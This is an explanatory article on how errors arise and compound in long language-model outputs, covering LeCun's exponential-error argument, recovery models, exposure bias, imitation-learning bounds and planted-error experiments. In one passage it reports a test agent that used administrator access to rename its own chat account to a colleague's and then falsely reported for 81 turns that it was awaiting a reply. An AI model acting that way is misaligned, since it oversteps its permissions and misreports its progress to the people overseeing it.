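# Where errors first appear in long AI outputs and how they spread

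## What is a first error, and how do errors add up over many steps?

A large language model produces text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes the text so far as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the calculation is the same at every position and that no hidden state carries over from one token to the next. Each calculation therefore depends only on the text so far, and a wrong token becomes part of the input to all later calculations just as a correct one would.

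A mistake in one of a hundred separate answers spoils only that answer, but a mistake early in a hundred-line output may spoil most of what follows. It may also do no harm, or the model may correct it two lines later.

### Steps, runs and kinds of error

Most studies of long outputs count steps instead of tokens. A step is a natural unit of the output, such as a sentence in a factual article, a line in a chain of reasoning (the working that a model writes out before its answer), or one turn of an agent. An agent is a language model that calls tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line, receives the result and chooses its next action. It depends on a scaffold, the software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools and keeps track of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness and counts it as part of the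 agent. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of steps from one attempt at a task. A prefix is the run so far, the only part available to a live monitor.

Suppose a model adds up ten amounts on an invoice and writes a running total on each line. The correct totals are 20, 47, 72, 82, 94, 102, 118, 132, 141 and 152. In line 3 the model writes 62 instead of 72. It adds correctly from there, so every later total is ten too low. In line 8 it compares its total of 122 with a printed subtotal of 132 and detects the difference. It re-adds the last two amounts, finds no mistake, and in line 9 attributes the difference to rounding. Its final total in line 10 is 142 instead of 152.

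The first error is the earliest incorrect step, whether or not the model later repairs it. In this run it is line 3. The decisive error is the one that determines the eventual failure. Here it is also line 3, because a correct total there would have led to a correct answer. The two can differ when the model repairs a mistake. If the model had written 46 in line 2 and immediately changed it to 47, line 2 would hold the first error and line 3 the decisive one. The first visible sign of the error comes in line 8, five lines after the error itself. Lock-in, the point in a failed run after which observers saw no recovery, falls at line 9, where the model abandons its check. Lock-in does not prove that recovery had become impossible, since the model could have returned to line 3 even from line 10.

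Whether a step counts as incorrect depends on how it is scored. In the invoice run, lines 4 to 10 all show wrong totals, yet each adds its own amount correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which measures how long models can carry out a simple plan, uses two scores for this reason. Step accuracy depends only on whether the update from one step to the next is right, whatever state it started from, so the invoice run gets nine lines out of ten. Task accuracy requires that the run contain no mistake so far, so the run fails from line 3 onward.

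In agent runs, the gap between an error and its symptom can be much longer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have undone the renaming, because the agent had already made that change in the chat system, outside its own text.

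The same researchers had a language model, Claude, read 88 failed runs from a public collection and mark the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. In 40 runs, this was the same step that human annotators had labelled as decisive. In 37 it came before the labelled step. In the other 11 it came after, mostly because the humans had picked a real error that the agents later repaired. So when two studies disagree about where errors fall, part of the reason may be that they define the error differently.

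### Position and hazard

The normalised first-error position is the number of the step with the first error divided by the total number of steps in the run. In the invoice it is 3/10, or 0.3. This lets us compare a ten-line sum with a 300-turn agent run, but the denominator is unreliable because runs that go wrong tend to get longer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An error at step 10 would then score 0.125 instead of 0.5, even though it happened no earlier. A live monitor also cannot use this measure, because the final length is unknown until the run ends.

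The hazard at a given step is the chance that a run fails there, given that it has not failed earlier. If 80 of 100 runs are intact after nine steps and four of those fail at step 10, the hazard at step 10 is 4/80, or 0.05. If hₖ is the hazard at step k, the chance of surviving all N steps is the product of (1 − hₖ) from k = 1 to N. This holds whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent. The hazard of a first error can be defined in the same way.

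### The constant-risk model

The simplest model gives each step the same probability p of being right, independently of the others, and allows no repair. The chance of n clean steps is then p^n. For p = 0.99 that is 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00004 after 1,000. Setting p^n equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the horizon, the length that a model reaches with probability s:

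n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the required success rate s is 0.5, the horizon is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Raising s to 0.9 shortens the horizon to about 10 and 105 steps, respectively.

When p is close to 1, the even-odds horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. People disagree about whether this is encouraging. In its summary of the pessimistic case, the LessWrong post describes the doubling as a small gain from an outstanding improvement. Sinha and colleagues are encouraged because raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps but makes the achievable task ten times longer. They offer the formula only as an illustration, and their own experiments do not make its assumptions.

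The model also gives a baseline for where first errors occur. With a constant 1 percent risk per step, among runs that contain at least one error, the median first error falls at step 38 in runs of 100 steps, a normalised position of 0.38. In runs of 500 steps, it falls at step 69, a position of about 0.14. Every step in this model is equally risky, but when a run contains several errors, the first tends to come early. Early first errors are therefore evidence that the opening steps are riskier only if they occur earlier than this baseline.

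### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of the formula is an argument against all autoregressive models. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then worked at Meta, made it in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides of a talk at MIT. He pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it, and writes e for the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His redesign is a system that first searches for a whole answer, in an abstract representation, by minimising a cost function, and only then turns it into words.

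The slide appears again, in the same words, in a March 2024 talk by LeCun (2024). PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that by September 2025 he had added the qualification "assuming independence of errors". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LeCun, by then at his own company AMI, still regarded large language models as a dead end. His 2023 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things these models do badly. But *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that they perform very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. Programs and derivations are long outputs that one wrong symbol can ruin, so this concession is hard to reconcile with any large, fixed e.

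The formula does not determine the size of e. A 50% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an error requires an error rate of about one in 14,000, which is demanding but possible in principle. The main dispute is about the formula's assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the risk of error is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired.

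Constant risk is the main target of Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They separate a small group of key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, from the large remainder that grammar and nearby text all but determine. If k of n tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is about

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so the result depends on how fast k grows. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, far more slowly than an exponential. If k grows like the square root of n, the decline lies somewhere between. If k levels off because a task contains only so many critical decisions, reliability levels off too.

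Arbuzov and colleagues have better evidence that k is small than that it grows slowly. They cite a measurement in which about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But if that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of a correct output still decays exponentially. If e_key = 0.01 and e_non = 0, an output of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and a 40 percent chance of being correct, while an output of 10,000 tokens has 900 key tokens and a chance of about 0.01 percent. When errors are independent, the chance of a correct output depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks over all positions, so concentrating the same total risk on fewer tokens barely changes it. To avoid exponential decay, the sum has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error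 rates together on one benchmark.

They also argue that uniformly compounding errors could not allow the gains seen from majority voting. Sampling several solutions and keeping the most common answer raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. Their conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because voting helps whenever right answers agree and wrong ones vary, which can happen even if each solution's chance of being correct is exactly (1 − e)^n.

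If errors are not independent, the share of error-free runs can be higher or lower than if they were. Imagine 100-step runs with an average error rate of 1 percent per step. If errors are independent, 37 percent of runs are error-free. If they cluster, with ten errors in each of a tenth of the runs, 90 percent are error-free. If every run contains exactly one error, no run is error-free. The average error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many long runs succeed. Experiments have found dependence, some of it harmful. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes errors on repetitive tasks that accumulate faster than independent errors would, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on.

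In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small inaccuracies accumulate in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that weighs earlier tokens, and that a wrong token appears only when the total crosses a threshold. They doubt that errors work like a coin toss at each step. They predict accuracy from the complexity of the task and two numbers, a basic noise rate and the count of plausible wrong tokens. The predictions closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of arithmetic-like tasks, with deviations in some cases. If their account is right, inaccuracies build up before the first wrong token in such a task without showing in the text.

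In the comments under the LessWrong post, the writer Gwern, whom Arbuzov and colleagues credit with the point, objected to LeCun's argument because a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error can therefore rise and then fall, whereas under (1 − e)^n it can only rise.

Another commenter defended the worry in a different form. However good the model, text sampled from it differs slightly, token by token, from what humans would write. These differences multiply over n tokens, so a typical model text becomes exponentially less probable as human writing as n grows. The mathematics is sound, but someone pointed out in the same thread that this kind of exponential decline arises for almost any two processes that differ at all. It would appear even if the model only used semicolons slightly too often. The decline measures resemblance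 to human writing and has no direct bearing on correctness, since improbable text need not be false.

### Adding recovery

Repairing errors raises the chance of a correct final answer, but the chance of a transcript with no errors is still p^n. If an answer counts as correct even when the model fixed an error along the way, then e in LeCun's formula must mean the probability of an error that the model never repairs. That probability is smaller than the ordinary error rate. When an error occurs, an observer cannot tell whether the model will repair it later.

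Miranda proposes a chain with two states, on track and off track, and a fixed chance of return at each step. If q is the chance of leaving the track and r is the chance of returning, the share of runs on track settles at r/(q + r) instead of falling to zero. For q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, that share is 0.89. The proposal is meant for models that can retry when a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, rejects their work. Miranda presents it as a test of which curve better fits success against length, and reports no results yet.

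Many runs also reach a point where they can no longer recover, so Wang and colleagues add a third state, failed, to the clean and contaminated states. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. How long it stays contaminated does not affect the relative odds of recovery and failure, so it recovers before it fails with probability r/(r + b).

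The long-run failure rate follows almost directly. A clean run slips with probability q, and a share b/(r + b) of slips end in failure, so the rate per step is close to q × b/(r + b). The exact figure is one minus the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions between clean and contaminated. With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and a clean start, the model gives:

| Recovery rate r | Chance that a contaminated run recovers | Long-run failure rate per step | Chance of surviving 100 steps | Mean steps to failure |
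|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.11 | 53 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.0046 | 0.64 | 220 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.0028 | 0.76 | 353 |

Wang and colleagues calculate survival figures of about 0.1 and 0.6 for recovery rates up to 0.25. The row for 0.45 applies the same matrix to a higher rate. Raising the recovery rate, r, from 0 to 0.45 cuts the long-run failure rate about tenfold. Without recovery, a model would have to make errors a tenth as often to achieve the same improvement.

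How much recovery helps depends on b. If errors turn into failures quickly, with b = 0.5, the same rise in r cuts the failure rate only from 0.030 to 0.016. An agent that sends messages or makes payments is closer to this case than a model writing a proof is, because the agent's actions can become irreversible within a step or two.

Survival is also a poor guide to whether a run is clean. With r = 0, more than half of the runs that survive 100 steps are contaminated and will eventually fail, whereas with r = 0.25 about nine in ten survivors are clean. The hazard also changes over time, even though q, r and b are fixed. Runs start clean, so none can fail at the first step, and the hazard at the second is only q × b, or 0.0015. Without recovery, it then climbs towards 0.030. A failure rate that rises early in a set of runs may therefore reflect only the delay between errors and the failures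 they cause.

Wang and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data. They could not have estimated r from the 95 failed runs they analysed. No agent fully removed the error in any of those runs, but the sample excluded runs in which an agent made a mistake, repaired it and went on to succeed. Estimating r requires successful runs as well as failed ones, or an experiment that inserts a known error into a prefix and counts how often the model recovers.

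## Does training on correct text leave a model unprepared for its own mistakes?

How well a model recovers from an error may depend on whether its training gave it any practice. The standard method gives it almost none with errors of its own. Developers take an existing text, show the model the first few tokens, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. At the following position they again supply the true text so far, whatever the model would have written. Researchers call this teacher forcing. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, training minimises the sum

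−log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Every prefix used to compute the log loss comes from the training text, but when the model generates, every token after the prompt comes from the model itself.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias. They expected errors to accumulate quickly, because a model that has written something odd must continue from a kind of input that was absent from its training. Human text does contain slips and corrections, but a model's slips may look different.

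### Scheduled sampling

A few months earlier, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, had made the same diagnosis and proposed a remedy. At each position during training, their method randomly picks either the true token or the model's own prediction as the next input. At first it almost always picks the true token, because an untrained model's output is nearly random, and it picks the true token less often as training proceeds.

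On image captions, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human-written captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that trained only on its own predictions scored 11.2. Inserting random words instead of the model's predictions gave 29.2, so part of the gain seems to have come from noise in general rather than practice with the model's own errors. On a sentence-parsing task, the score rose from 86.5 to 88.1, but Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the problem had been the mismatch between training and generation or ordinary overfitting.

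The method can also train the model towards the wrong next word. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the reference sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next word in the reference is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". The model needs to learn a good continuation of what it has actually written, and the reference text doesn't contain one.

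Scheduled sampling also forces training to proceed one position at a time, because each input depends on the tokens sampled before it, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out. This made little difference to the recurrent networks of 2015, which already worked that way, but it slows transformers, which can otherwise train on all positions of a text at once.

### The quadratic bound

Robotics researchers had encountered this problem earlier. Recordings of a good driver show how to keep a car in the middle of the road, but rarely how to bring it back from the verge. Learning only from such recordings is called behaviour cloning, and teacher forcing is the same method applied to text. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound under this method. Its upper bound on how much worse the learner can perform than the expert it imitates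 grows with the square of the task's length.

The argument is short. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner slips with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path. Assume the worst about what follows, namely that after one slip it gets every remaining step wrong. A slip at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, counting itself. The chance that the first slip comes at step t is at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

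ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

If the learner instead returns to the path at the next step, each slip adds one wrong step and the expected total is εT. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 1 wrong step, compared with about 50 if the learner stays off the path.

The bound overstates the damage in long tasks, because it keeps adding the risk of a first slip for runs that have already slipped. Under the same assumptions the exact figure is T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε. With ε = 0.01:

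| Steps T | Wrong steps if the learner returns at once | Bound εT(T + 1)/2 if it never returns | Exact figure if it never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,005 | 901 |

Growth is close to quadratic only while εT is well below 1. Beyond that, it slows because most runs have already left the path, and a run of T steps cannot contain more than T wrong steps.

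Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound more loosely, as T²ε, and then consider how recovery would change it. They define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs at rate ε, its extra loss is at most uTε. The value of u is small if the expert could repair the mistake within a few steps, but it may be close to T if the mistake wrecks the car, which makes the bound quadratic again. In the recovery models above, a return probability of 0.25 per step means that a slip leads to four wrong steps on average, so a 100-step run with ε = 0.01 would contain about four wrong steps.

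There is a catch in the linear bound. Its ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that the learner itself creates, including those that follow its mistakes. Behaviour cloning only keeps the error rate low in the expert's situations. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) deals with this directly:

1. Train a first policy, the rule that picks the learner's actions, on the expert's demonstrations.
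2. Run the policy and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies meets the linear bound, up to a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

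Step 3 is difficult for text because, as Ranzato and colleagues note, finding the best next word after an arbitrary prefix is generally intractable. Scheduled sampling uses the reference word instead, which is why it can train a model to write "walk walk".

### Measuring accumulated error

The bounds also provide a scale for measuring exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, compare a model with an oracle, a stand-in for the ideal writer. The error at one step is the divergence between the oracle's probabilities for the next token and the model's. Let ε be the average of this error over the first l steps when the prefixes are real text, and R its sum over the same number of steps when the model wrote the prefixes. Their two measures are

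AccErr(l) = R/ε

Excess error = 100% × (R − lε)/(lε)

If the model's own prefixes add no error, R equals lε, AccErr equals l and the excess is zero. In the theoretical worst case, AccErr reaches l². For example, an average error of 0.02 per step on real text should add up to 2 over 100 steps. If the total on the model's own text is 3, AccErr is 3 / 0.02 = 150 and the excess error is 50 percent.

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, on 20,000 passages from Wikipedia articles. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and continued the text to at most 512 tokens. AccErr grew almost quadratically with length, and excess error grew almost linearly. Perplexity, the standard test score for language models, did not reflect this growth because it is computed only on real prefixes. It correlated at 0.9997 with the average error per step but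 at only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text.

Error can grow "almost quadratically" and still stay far below the worst case. When the model always picked the most probable token, accumulation raised the total error by 61 percent in one of the paper's results and by over 70 percent in another. In the worst case, accumulation would multiply the error in a text of several hundred tokens by several hundred.

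The method of choosing tokens greatly affected the excess error, even with the same model. Sampling at random from the model's probabilities cut the excess to 39 percent, and flattening those probabilities first, which makes unlikely tokens more common, cut it to 25 percent. Always choosing the top token had produced loops, with one sentence about a blockade repeated again and again. But the sample continuation from the flattened probabilities described General Grant's arrest at an invented "Battle of Camp Amish". Excess error evidently measures how far a text has drifted from the kind the model was trained on, so it can miss a fluent falsehood. The oracle adds some uncertainty because it was another GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same articles, and a looping prefix was probably as unlike its training text as that of the model under test.

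### Evidence that the effect is small

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached a much milder conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. If exposure bias is serious, a model should write noticeably better after real text than after its own, and the gap should widen as this preceding text, the prefix, gets longer. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both kinds of prefix. On five automatic measures of quality and diversity, the score after real text was between 0.998 and 1.008 times the score after the model's own text. The ratio barely changed as prefixes grew from 20 to 60 tokens, and prefixes of 80 or 100 tokens gave similar results.

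Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations 3.61 when the 60-token prefix was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it. Their ratings of how well the continuation fit its context differed by about 3 percent, again with no clear trend.

He and colleagues then damaged the prefixes on purpose. Replacing 30 percent of the tokens with random ones lowered the score by around 10 percent, so the model was sensitive to bad input. But when they shuffled the words of a prefix and let the model write for a while before scoring it, the damage faded as the model's own text grew longer. They call this self-recovery and suspect that it counteracts exposure bias. Shuffled words are a crude mistake, though, and wrong answers planted in a chat history (covered in a later section) are harder to dismiss as noise.

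The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions. If random sampling produces an excess of 39 percent at around 500 tokens, and the excess grows linearly with length, it should be under 5 percent at 60 tokens. He and colleagues, using different measures, also found gaps of a few percent or less at that length. The text they tested was probably too short to show a slow accumulation. Both studies measured how natural the text was, not whether it was true.

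Worse output towards the end of a text is weak evidence of accumulation anyway, as a study of machine translation shows. It was common knowledge that translation systems did better on the left half of a sentence than on the right, and researchers usually blamed errors spreading from left to right. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, trained some models to write sentences backwards. If spreading errors were the main cause, these models should do better on the right half, which they write first. They also gave each model the correct preceding words during translation, so that no earlier error could spread. For English to Chinese, the BLEU scores were:

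| Writing direction | Half of the sentence | Normal | With correct preceding words | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Left, written first | 7.41 | 9.11 | 1.70 |
| Left to right | Right, written second | 5.91 | 8.55 | 2.64 |
| Right to left | Right, written first | 5.77 | 7.54 | 1.77 |
| Right to left | Left, written second | 7.01 | 9.83 | 2.82 |

The half of the output written second gains more from correct input, whether the model writes left to right or right to left, which indicates that errors spread. Yet the left half is better in every comparison, even when the model writes it last or when no errors can spread. Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar. English, German and, less consistently, Chinese tend to put the main subject early and the modifiers after it, and the early part is easier to predict. In Japanese, which has the opposite order, the right half was better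 in both writing directions. A study of where errors fall therefore has to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the difficulty of the later text.

### When length does not matter

He and colleagues also question whether teacher forcing is biased. The log losses at each position add up to the log loss of the whole text, so training already fits the distribution the model later generates from. If the fit were perfect, the model's own prefixes would have the same distribution as real ones.

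Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turn this idea into a guarantee. A learner trains with the log loss on n complete demonstrations, each H steps long. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where J is the average total score, R is the range of possible total scores, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length H does not appear.

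The proof uses the fact that the learner follows the expert's path until its first error, which here means any departure from that path. The chance of an error somewhere in the run is therefore the same whether we test the learner along the expert's path or let it run freely. A run without an error loses nothing, so the average loss is at most R times that chance. If 2 percent of runs contain an error and each run gets a single mark between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most 0.02, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

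This does not contradict the quadratic bound, which takes an error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues ask how rare training can make errors, and they find that the chance of any departure in a whole run shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The result has several conditions:

- The set of available policies must include the expert itself.
- The range of the total score must not grow with length. A single pass-or-fail mark satisfies this. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly.
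- The complexity of the policies, log |Π|, must not grow with length. It usually stays under control if the same parameters serve every step, as they do in a transformer.
- The expert must be deterministic, which writers are not. For an expert with random choices and a single mark, the guarantee still doesn't depend on length, but it improves only as 1/√n. If every step earns points, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H².

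In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the task length rose from 50 to 500 steps. It did widen in the only language task, where a small GPT-2 had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer bracket strings requiring a more complex expert, and they found that the size of the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also grew with length. That is consistent with their theory, but many long writing tasks presumably also require a more complex expert than short ones do.

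The first condition is also doubtful for language models, since no model of limited size can represent all the text on the internet exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to whole outputs. They show that when the condition fails, training with the log loss can select a model whose distance from the target is of the order of ε²H, up to a ceiling, even though a model at distance ε² is available. Here H is the length of the output in tokens, so a best available distance of 0.001 could become something like 0.1 at 100 tokens.

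Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective made up of separate losses for each token can avoid growth in proportion to H in the worst case. This includes the objectives of online methods such as DAgger. A method that avoids the growth exists in principle, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. These worst-case results do not establish how large the effect is in real language models.

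### Flaws that training itself creates

In the failures described so far, the model has learned the right behaviour on correct prefixes and fails only once it leaves them. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan distinguish this from cases where teacher forcing teaches the model the wrong thing from the start.

Suppose a model is trained to write out the ten-step route through a maze in which five corridors leave the entrance and none of them branches. Teacher forcing always supplies the correct first step when the model predicts the other nine, so the model can get those nine right by learning to follow a corridor, and it may never learn to look for the exit. If it guesses the first step, its accuracy on correct prefixes averages 92 percent per step, but it gets only one route in five right. The constant-risk formula would have predicted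 0.92¹⁰, or 43 percent.

In this example, the model makes its decisive error at step 1 and every later step follows correctly from it, so errors do not accumulate. Getting better at recovering from mistakes would help only if the model could also tell a wrong corridor from the right one, which it failed to learn.

### Training on the model's own outputs

DAgger needed an expert to show what to do after a mistake, and for text a stronger language model can now fill that role. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the off-policy form, the student learns from texts that the teacher wrote, as in teacher forcing. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case bound for this form that grows with the square of the length. The theorem bounds the total variation distance between whole outputs, and the bound is loose because that distance never exceeds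 1 and adding up the differences at each step gives a bound that grows only linearly.

In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position of it. After "I took a walk", a competent teacher would favour a full stop or "in the park" over a second "walk". *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), which applies the method to heavily compressed models, describes the change as one in which prefixes receive supervision. A common objective, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets it out, is to minimise the average of

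log [π_S(x)/π_T(x)]

over texts x that the student writes, where π_S(x) and π_T(x) are the probabilities that student and teacher assign to the text. The student pays a heavy penalty for writing something the teacher finds very improbable, but almost none for failing to try things the teacher might have written. It can therefore end up with a narrower range than the teacher. The teacher's advice may also be poor after a badly flawed prefix, since the teacher would seldom have written such a prefix itself.

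Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, but scores the result instead of comparing each token with a teacher's choice. Ranzato and colleagues used an early version, called MIXER, in 2015. A model choosing at random from a vocabulary of about 10,000 words would almost never produce a good sentence, so MIXER began with teacher forcing and gradually let the model write more of each sentence itself. The reward was a BLEU or similar score for the finished text. MIXER beat the teacher-forced models on summarisation, translation and captioning. A single reward at the end carries much less information than a teacher's probabilities at every token. But a run that goes wrong and recovers can receive as high a reward as one without errors, so the model can in principle learn to recover without any training aimed specifically at self-correction.

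Recent evidence mostly concerns whether training a model on its own outputs improves results, rather than whether it reduces the accumulation of errors. Errors still accumulate in newer systems. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) used 1,000 examples with responses of over 100 tokens to test a student model that handles images and text and was trained by ordinary distillation. The gap between the model's accumulated error on its own prefixes and on correct ones widened with length. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods produce better output than off-policy ones but usually train more slowly. That improvement could reflect fewer errors per token, with the same tendency to accumulate. *DistillLens* also reduced exposure bias substantially compared with standard distillation while training only on fixed texts, so exposure bias can be reduced without training on the model's own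 outputs.

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test on a smaller task, converting written English into phonetic symbols. In *Mitigating the Exposure Bias in Sentence-Level Grapheme-to-Phoneme (G2P) Transduction*, they trained a model of about 300 million parameters with a variant of scheduled sampling that inserts the model's own predictions mainly where it tends to be wrong. AccErr moved much closer to the line for no accumulation. The share of wrong symbols fell from 24.1 to 22.0 percent on passages of four or five sentences, and from 17.7 to 15.6 percent on passages of one to three. Both drops are 2.1 percentage points, but the longer passages should have improved clearly more if less accumulation were the whole explanation.

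He and colleagues found the reverse of exposure bias in ScratchGAN, a model trained without any teacher forcing. In most of their measurements, it predicted the next word better after its own text than after real text. ScratchGAN's developers acknowledged that it still wrote worse than a teacher-forced model.

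## Do earlier mistakes in the context cause later ones?

Exposure bias covers any difference between a model's own text and the text it learned from. A narrower hypothesis, called self-conditioning, is that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes once its context contains its own earlier ones.

Agent logs appear to be good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. *SWE-agent* (2024) tested an early coding agent, built on GPT-4 Turbo, on 2,294 software repair tasks. The agent's tools rejected any edit that would have introduced a syntax error and returned an error message. When the agent set out to make an edit, it eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but after one failed attempt that rate dropped to 57.2 percent, and it fell further with each new failure. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a run in which an agent tried 183 times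 to replace text in the same file and failed every time, until it reached its cost limit.

But a hard task can cause both the first failure and the next. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 5 percent of edits failing, and half are hard, with 50 percent failing. Suppose also that no failure influences another. Overall, 72.5 percent of edits succeed. After a failure, the task is probably a hard one, so the next edit on it succeeds only 54 percent of the time.

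The agent had edits rejected in 53 percent of the tasks it failed to solve and 40 percent of the tasks it solved. The rejected edits may have caused some of the failures, or harder tasks may have led to more of both. *RetryRoute* (2026), a study of AI image editing, gives a clearer example of the role of difficulty. One model succeeded on 73.3 percent of requests, but on only 43.6 percent of those that a different model had just failed. *RetryRoute* attributes the drop to some requests being difficult for both models. To find out whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change the history.

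### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues did this in a 2026 ICLR conference paper, using a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. Because the dictionary and the user's words give the model all the knowledge and planning it needs, it can only make mistakes in execution.

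Five of the seven open models in the main test, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, made no mistakes on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the horizon formula, a constant error rate of about 4.5 percent per turn would produce that result. In separate long tests, models looked up numbers almost perfectly and added two numbers almost perfectly, so neither skill alone explains the mistakes. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up each number.

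Turn accuracy, the share of updates that follow correctly from the previous total, fell steadily as the runs went on. The growing length of the context or the growing number of mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Any decline since turn 1 when the history is entirely correct must come from length, and any further decline as the share of wrong replies rises must come from the errors.

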